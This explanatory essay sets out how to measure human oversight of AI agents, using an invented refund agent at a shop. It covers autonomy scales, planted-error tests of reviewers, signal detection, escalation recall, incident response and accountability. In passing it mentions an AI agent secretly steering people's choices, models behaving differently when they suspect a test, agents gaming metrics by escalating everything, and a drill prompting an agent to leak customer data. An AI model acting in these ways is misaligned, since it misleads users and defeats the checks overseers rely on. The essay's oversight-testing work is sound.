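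Anthropic could see only single actions by other companies' agents. Of nearly a million, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. A Claude model made these judgements and sometimes wrongly labelled actions as involving a person, so 73% is probably too high. Even 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and the share is low partly because almost half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo an edit. The refund agent's share of irreversible actions would be far higher, because it emails a customer about nearly every request.

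### Tests that assign a level

Feng and colleagues propose using an "assisted evaluation" to place an agent on their five-level scale. The agent attempts a set of tasks while a user, either a person or another AI agent, is on standby. In the first round the user gives no help, and an agent that reaches a chosen success rate is at level 5. If it falls short, the user may approve or reject its actions in the next round, as at level 4. The user gets more involved each round until the agent reaches the chosen rate. The agent's level corresponds to the least involvement it needed to do so.

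Suppose the owner sets T at 95% (all the shop's figures are invented). The refund agent gets 88% of test requests right on its own, 93% when a clerk approves or rejects its decisions, and 96% when she also answers questions about policy. Only the last figure meets T, so the agent is at level 3. If T were 85%, the agent would be at level 5 because it would meet T without help.

This test usefully ties autonomy to a standard of performance. But a success rate doesn't show how bad the remaining failures are, and a clerk on standby in a test is probably more alert than one who has been approving refunds for hours. The result also doesn't distinguish between an agent that stalls without a user because its developers made it wait for approval and one that fails because it makes too many mistakes alone.

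Code inspection can measure autonomy without running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They rated each on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, whether it consults a person, and how well people can observe it. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent seeks human input always, never or only when deciding whether to stop. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user.

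The method is cheap and carries no risk that an agent will do damage during the test. Three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less about what actions an application could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools. The larger limitation is that an evaluator could find the shop's $200 rule in the code but could not tell whether the clerk reads what she approves.

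### How long a system can do without attention

Robotics researchers measure autonomy by time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect tolerance as how long a robot can go without a person's attention before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable minimum. If NT is the neglect tolerance and IE is the effort of each interaction, roughly the time it takes, the share of a person's time that the robot demands is

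attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

If the clerk spends 10 minutes instructing the refund agent and it then works acceptably for 50, the agent takes up a sixth of her time, so in principle she could run six of them. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use neglect tolerance in this way to work out how a person could use their free time for other tasks or more robots.

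Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge the measure's weaknesses. A robot that drives towards an obstacle at half the speed takes twice as long to need help, so slowing it down raises its neglect tolerance without making the robot any better. If researchers measure the time until a user intervenes, the score also depends on trust, since a nervous user steps in sooner. A robot can also seem effective while heading quickly into a dead end. The refund agent would seem very effective while it misread the courier's dates, because it would still settle 20 requests a minute.

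A long neglect tolerance is not always desirable either. *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions* (2017) points out that such values are not intrinsically good, and that medical professionals may want a less independent agent than people scheduling meetings would.

### Why the amount does not settle the matter

Interruption counts alone don't show how well a person oversees an agent. If two shop clerks each interrupt their agent twice in a week, one may have caught both of the agent's two mistakes and the other only two of 40, yet their usage logs would look the same. More interruptions could likewise come from a better clerk or a worse agent.

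Some measures treat more autonomy as an achievement. In *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025) calculate the share of its decisions that an AI system makes alone. They want to expose companies that sell hidden human labour as AI, which is a real problem, and they put any supposed AI product that scores below 0.5 in that category. In their single case study, a system scored 0.38 and its replacement scored 0.85, above their example target of 0.8.

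The shop's agent would score 0.96 because it decides 960 of 1,000 requests without the clerk. It would still score 0.96 in a week when it misread every date. The owner could raise the score to 1 by abolishing the $200 rule, which would also remove the only human check. The coefficient is a reasonable test of whether a product is really automated, but it should not be used to decide how automated a product ought to be.

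### Planting errors

Mitchell and colleagues suggested planting errors to keep a reviewer alert, and the same errors can also measure how well she reviews. The owner adds wrong refunds to the clerk's queue and counts how many the clerk refuses.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, discuss AI companies that delegate their own research to agents. They propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and reporting the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Other industries already run similar tests. The paper mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to the laboratory, mixed in with real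 patients' samples. AI companies have begun to test their monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

A single detection rate can mislead because it depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one programming task and 8% in another. The shop should therefore plant several kinds of error, such as wrong amounts, wrong customers and misread dates, and report the detection rate for each. An average would not show that a clerk catches every wrong amount but no misread dates.

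The rate also depends on how much the reviewer has time to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in drafts about companies and had an AI model review them. The model caught none without lookups, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. This was one model and not a person, but a clerk with 15 seconds for each refund probably faces the same constraint. A test that gives her two minutes for each would overstate what she catches in normal work.

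Planting errors is a better way to test a reviewer than measuring how busy they look. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. They also took almost twice as long. A manager who judged reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could easily rank the best ones last.

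### Telling wrong refunds from right ones

A clerk who refused every refund would catch every planted error, so a high catch rate alone doesn't show that a person can tell good requests from bad ones. Signal detection theory measures that ability separately from the person's readiness to raise an alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

The test needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong refunds that the clerk refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct refunds that she refuses. Her ability to tell them apart is

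d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A clerk who guesses has a d′ of 0, no matter how many refunds she refuses.

Suppose the owner tests her clerk three times.

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 60% | 10% | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 |
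| The same prompt, after the owner tells her to be stricter | 80% | 30% | 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.36 |
| A prompt that adds the order number and the customer's message | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 |

The new prompt made the clerk better at telling wrong refunds from right ones. The lecture only made her more suspicious of everything, and she became slightly worse at telling them apart. But the two worked equally well if judged only by the hit rate.

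The same calculation helps interpret published results. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, d′ was about 1.3 when people saw a short description and about 1.8 when the prompt showed the action's overall effect, so the second prompt improved people's discrimination and did not just make them more wary. Readers cannot calculate d′ for Anthropic's 1,053 testers because the company did not publish their false-alarm rate.

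The formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for correct and wrong refunds, and it fails when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%. It also doesn't account for how common errors are. If 2% of large refunds are wrong, 1,000 large refunds would include 20 wrong ones. With the best prompt, the clerk would refuse 16 of those and 98 of the 980 correct ones, so about six in seven of her refusals would be mistaken.

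The test should include some correct refunds that look unusual. A clerk who refuses anything unusual could do well on a test where only the errors look unusual. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that someone who watches a system and steps in on exceptions needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones. A customer's claim for three broken lamps at once may be valid because the delivery went badly, while an error such as a misread date looks ordinary.

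### Does she rely on the agent when she should?

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. How often a user agrees with the system is a bad measure of this, because the appropriate rate of agreement depends on how often the system is right.

A better test records the clerk's decision before she sees the agent's, then lets her change it. Both are right in most cases, so the informative cases are those where they disagree and one of them is right. Suppose that in 16 of 200 requests the clerk is wrong and the agent is right, and she switches to the agent's answer in 12 of them (75%). In another 10 she is right and the agent is wrong, and she keeps her answer in only four (40%). She usually accepts the agent's good advice, but she also accepts its bad advice too often.

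Following an AI system's bad advice can leave people worse off than having no system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. The approval test would not detect this effect, because a clerk who sees the agent's answer first never records what she would have decided without it.

### Does the agent ask at the right moments?

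The clerk's performance also depends on what the agent sends her. Two measures from information retrieval apply to escalation. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were worth asking, and recall is the share of cases needing a person that the agent raised.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks that no agent could complete without asking for help. Each task was missing three to five pieces of information, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". The agent discovered most of these gaps only after starting work. If it asked about a gap, a simulated colleague supplied the missing information. The colleague replied to any other question by saying it was irrelevant.

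They combine the two measures into one score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This form of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%.

The models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, found 61% of the gaps in those tasks, and 54% of its questions were relevant. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than about 9%. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions, especially since the researchers found that training improved a smaller model's judgement.

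Suppose 30 of the shop's 1,000 requests need a person. The agent escalates 36 requests, including 18 of those 30. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 60% and its Ask-F1 is about 55%. Ask-F1 gives equal weight to unnecessary questions and missed cases, but missed cases are worse for this shop. An unnecessary question takes the clerk a minute or two, while one of the 12 missed requests could be from the customer who cut her hand. The owner should look at recall first, and separately for the serious cases. To calculate recall, somebody has to read a sample of the requests that the agent did not escalate.

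*Act or Escalate?* (2026) takes costs into account. If a mistake costs R times as much as asking, an agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. For a $30 refund, this threshold is about 97%, the same as under Horvitz's rule. The test gives the agent cases at different levels of accuracy and finds the level at which it asks half the time. If that level is 80% for the refund agent, it is acting on many decisions it should hand over.

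### Breaches, delays and takeovers

An agent that oversteps its permissions ten times in trivial ways may be safer than one that does so once in a serious way, so violations can be weighted by severity. For example, viewing an order unnecessarily might count as 1, making a payment above the limit as 10, and sending an email that reveals a customer's address as 100.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and a total can still hide the most serious breach, so the owner should record that breach separately. Pistillo and colleagues ask for a description of every case in which an agent made a decision that the company had reserved for people. It also helps to count attempts and successes separately, because an attempt that a payment system blocks shows both that the agent misbehaved and that the limit held.

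When something goes wrong, the damage depends on how long the response takes. Pistillo and colleagues divide this time into the intervals from the agent's action to an alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident disclosed by OpenAI, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A report that the company responded "within three minutes" would be accurate but would omit nearly all the delay.

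Alerts can wait much longer for review when many arrive together. Reviewers who handle about 50 cases a week would need roughly two years to clear 5,000 alerts.

After stopping an agent, people still have to find the cause of the failure and repair the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists further measures for long runs, including how often people blame the wrong cause and which effects remain after they have restored the system. At the shop, the clerk might restore every order record in an hour but never get back the money. She might also blame the courier for the late parcels and restart the agent, which would then misread the next day's dates.

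The owner can measure most of this in a drill. She feeds a misread date into a test copy of the system without telling the clerk when, then records when the clerk notices the error, when she stops the agent and whether she finds the cause.

The owner should separately test whether the clerk can take over, once the agent has run for several weeks with little help. The owner switches the agent off for a morning, has the clerk decide 100 ordinary requests, and compares her mistakes and speed with those from before the agent arrived. The requests should include some unfinished cases, since taking over involves working out what the agent has already done. The owner also should not always tell the clerk when a takeover is necessary. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

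### Testing accountability

Accountability seems harder to test because it concerns obligations as well as performance. But two practical tests would reveal many failures before they harm customers.

In the first test, the owner picks 20 refunds and gives the logs to someone from outside the shop, who tries to reconstruct each decision from those records alone. The agent's own explanation doesn't count as a record. The outsider has to establish what information the agent used, which rule it applied, who approved the payment, what that person saw on the screen and who set the limit. The owner then checks the answers against what she knows. The Lopez refund would fail because its log does not show what the prompt left out.

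The other test is whether the person named as responsible could have changed the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* holds that intervening requires the opportunity, the capability and the resources to stop or override a system. At the shop, this comes down to information, time and authority:

- **Information:** the manager predicts which kinds of request the agent handles badly, and the owner compares her answers with the test results.
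- **Time:** the owner compares how long the clerk has for each approval with how long a careful check takes.
- **Authority:** the manager lowers a limit, reverses a refund and switches the agent off, without asking anyone's permission or calling the platform for help.

A person can have all three and still follow the agent's lead. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agent secretly promoted one option and they chose it 86% of the time. They therefore suggest planting flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for people and counting how many the responsible person overrides. If the manager approves a plainly bad proposal to raise the weekly cap, her approval of a real one is little evidence that she judged it for herself.

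### A scorecard for the refund agent

After ten weeks of testing, the owner puts the results on one page. She set the pass marks beforehand, so that she could not adjust them to suit the results.

| Measure | Result | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on 3,000 test requests | 99.4% | At least 99% | Pass |
| Consistency over repeated runs | 0.98 | At least 0.95 | Pass |
| Same decision when a request is reworded | 98% | At least 97% | Pass |
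| Serious breaches of permission | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Escalation precision | 50% | At least 30% | Pass |
| Escalation recall | 60% | At least 90% | **Fail** |
| Planted wrong refunds that the clerk refused | 11 of 40 | At least 28 | **Fail** |
| Correct refunds that the clerk refused | 18 of 360 | At most 36 | Pass |
| Time from first wrong payment to stopping the agent, in a drill | 47 minutes | At most 10 minutes | **Fail** |
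| Money recovered from past mistaken refunds | 35% | At least 80% | **Fail** |
| Clerk's mistakes on 100 requests with the agent off | 9 | At most 4 | **Fail** |
| Decisions that an outsider could reconstruct | 12 of 20 | At least 18 | **Fail** |
| Manager could change limits and reverse a refund | Yes | Yes | Pass |

The agent passes every reliability test, and a supplier could truthfully advertise those results, but the shop fails most of the tests of what happens when the agent is wrong.

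Counting the seven passes against the six failures would be a mistake, because good consistency cannot make up for a clerk missing most of the errors she is shown. Each failure also calls for a different remedy.

The clerk's 11 refusals out of 40 are too few to be bad luck. Allowing for chance, her true refusal rate is probably between 16% and 43%, well below the 70% the owner wanted. This does little harm in a normal week, because with 40 large refunds a week and an error rate of 0.6%, only about one wrong refund a month reaches her. The danger is that the owner is relying on a check that barely works, and would keep relying on it if an update raised the agent's error rate. The owner should improve the prompt and test the clerk again.

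The 47 minutes matter more because, at the rate of the misread dates, the agent would pay out $5,640 by mistake before anyone stopped it. The shop would recover about a third of that. The owner chose ten minutes as the pass mark because it would limit mistaken payments to $1,200, which the shop could bear. Telling the clerk to watch more closely is unlikely to cut the delay by 37 minutes, but a program that pauses payments when one courier's refunds jump could. Holding each payment for an hour would let the shop recover more of the money.

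Low escalation recall means the agent handles about 12 requests a week that should go to a person. Until recall improves, the shop can send the clerk every message that mentions an injury, a threat or a lawyer. The clerk's nine mistakes suggest that she needs regular practice on ordinary requests. Because the reconstruction result was poor, the platform needs to record what each prompt displayed.

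The shop's present arrangements don't justify a $30,000 weekly cap, but the agent needn't lose its freedom to refund late parcels. The owner could lower the cap now, make the repairs and raise it again if a second round of tests goes better.

### How people can game the measures

Every measure on the scorecard can be gamed. An agent can raise its recall by escalating everything, and a clerk can catch every planted error by refusing everything, so the scorecard also has to report precision and false alarms. A company can shorten its reported response time by measuring from the alert instead of from the first wrong action.

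A supplier might also adjust the agent until it passes a particular set of requests. Chatrath and colleagues guard against this by choosing the rule for human review on one set of cases, then testing it unchanged on a separate set. The shop should likewise withhold some of its test requests from the platform and replace them regularly.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted flaws probably overstate how often real flaws are caught, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A clerk who knows that the owner plants four errors a week may stop reading carefully once she has found four. The owner could vary the number, include weeks with none and make the planted refunds look like real ones.

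### Events too rare to count

The scorecard shows zero serious breaches, but it covers only ten weeks, and some of the worst failures are too rare to appear in that time. If the agent leaks a customer's address once in 100,000 requests, a shop that handles 1,000 requests a week would see a leak about once every two years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the shop would need about 300,000 requests without a leak, which would take almost six years.

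Leaks are rare, so the owner should test the barrier instead of waiting for one. She can instruct a test copy of the agent, in fifty different ways, to email an order's details to an address that is not on the order, and check whether the email system blocks every attempt. If the barrier sits outside the agent, the same rule applies to every attempt, so a few dozen varied attempts are much more informative than a few dozen days without a leak. She should also count blocked attempts in normal use, because they happen more often than leaks and a sudden rise would be a warning.

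These tests cover only the failures that somebody has anticipated. Spending caps and withheld permissions also limit some unanticipated failures, which is a reason to keep them even when the system scores well on every test.

### Who should run the tests

The platform can run the reliability tests most cheaply, since the same agent serves many shops, but it profits from good results. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue autonomy certificates. A developer would submit the agent with evidence that it operates at or below a certain level of autonomy, and the body would run private tests before certifying it. The certificate would need to be renewed if the agent's tools or surroundings changed.

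Independent assessment is of little use without access to the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues describe the most extensive outside assessment of an AI company's research so far, in which most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of the computing power set aside for safety was also dropped partway through. An assessor should be able to say publicly what the company withheld.

No outside certificate could cover the rest of the scorecard, because the results depend on the shop's own clerk, manager and records. The same certified agent might be well supervised in one shop and hardly supervised in another. The shop therefore has to run those tests itself, preferably using someone other than the manager who chose the agent or the clerk whose work is being tested. For example, its outside bookkeeper could plant the errors and try to reconstruct the 20 decisions.

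The clerk should help decide what counts as an error. If the owner uses the results to discipline her, she has an incentive to refuse more refunds than she should, or to ask a colleague which ones are fake. The results are more useful for judging the arrangement than the person, since a clerk who misses 29 of 40 planted errors may have been shown a prompt that hides the evidence. The owner should repeat the tests whenever the platform changes the model, the agent gets a new tool or a different clerk takes over.
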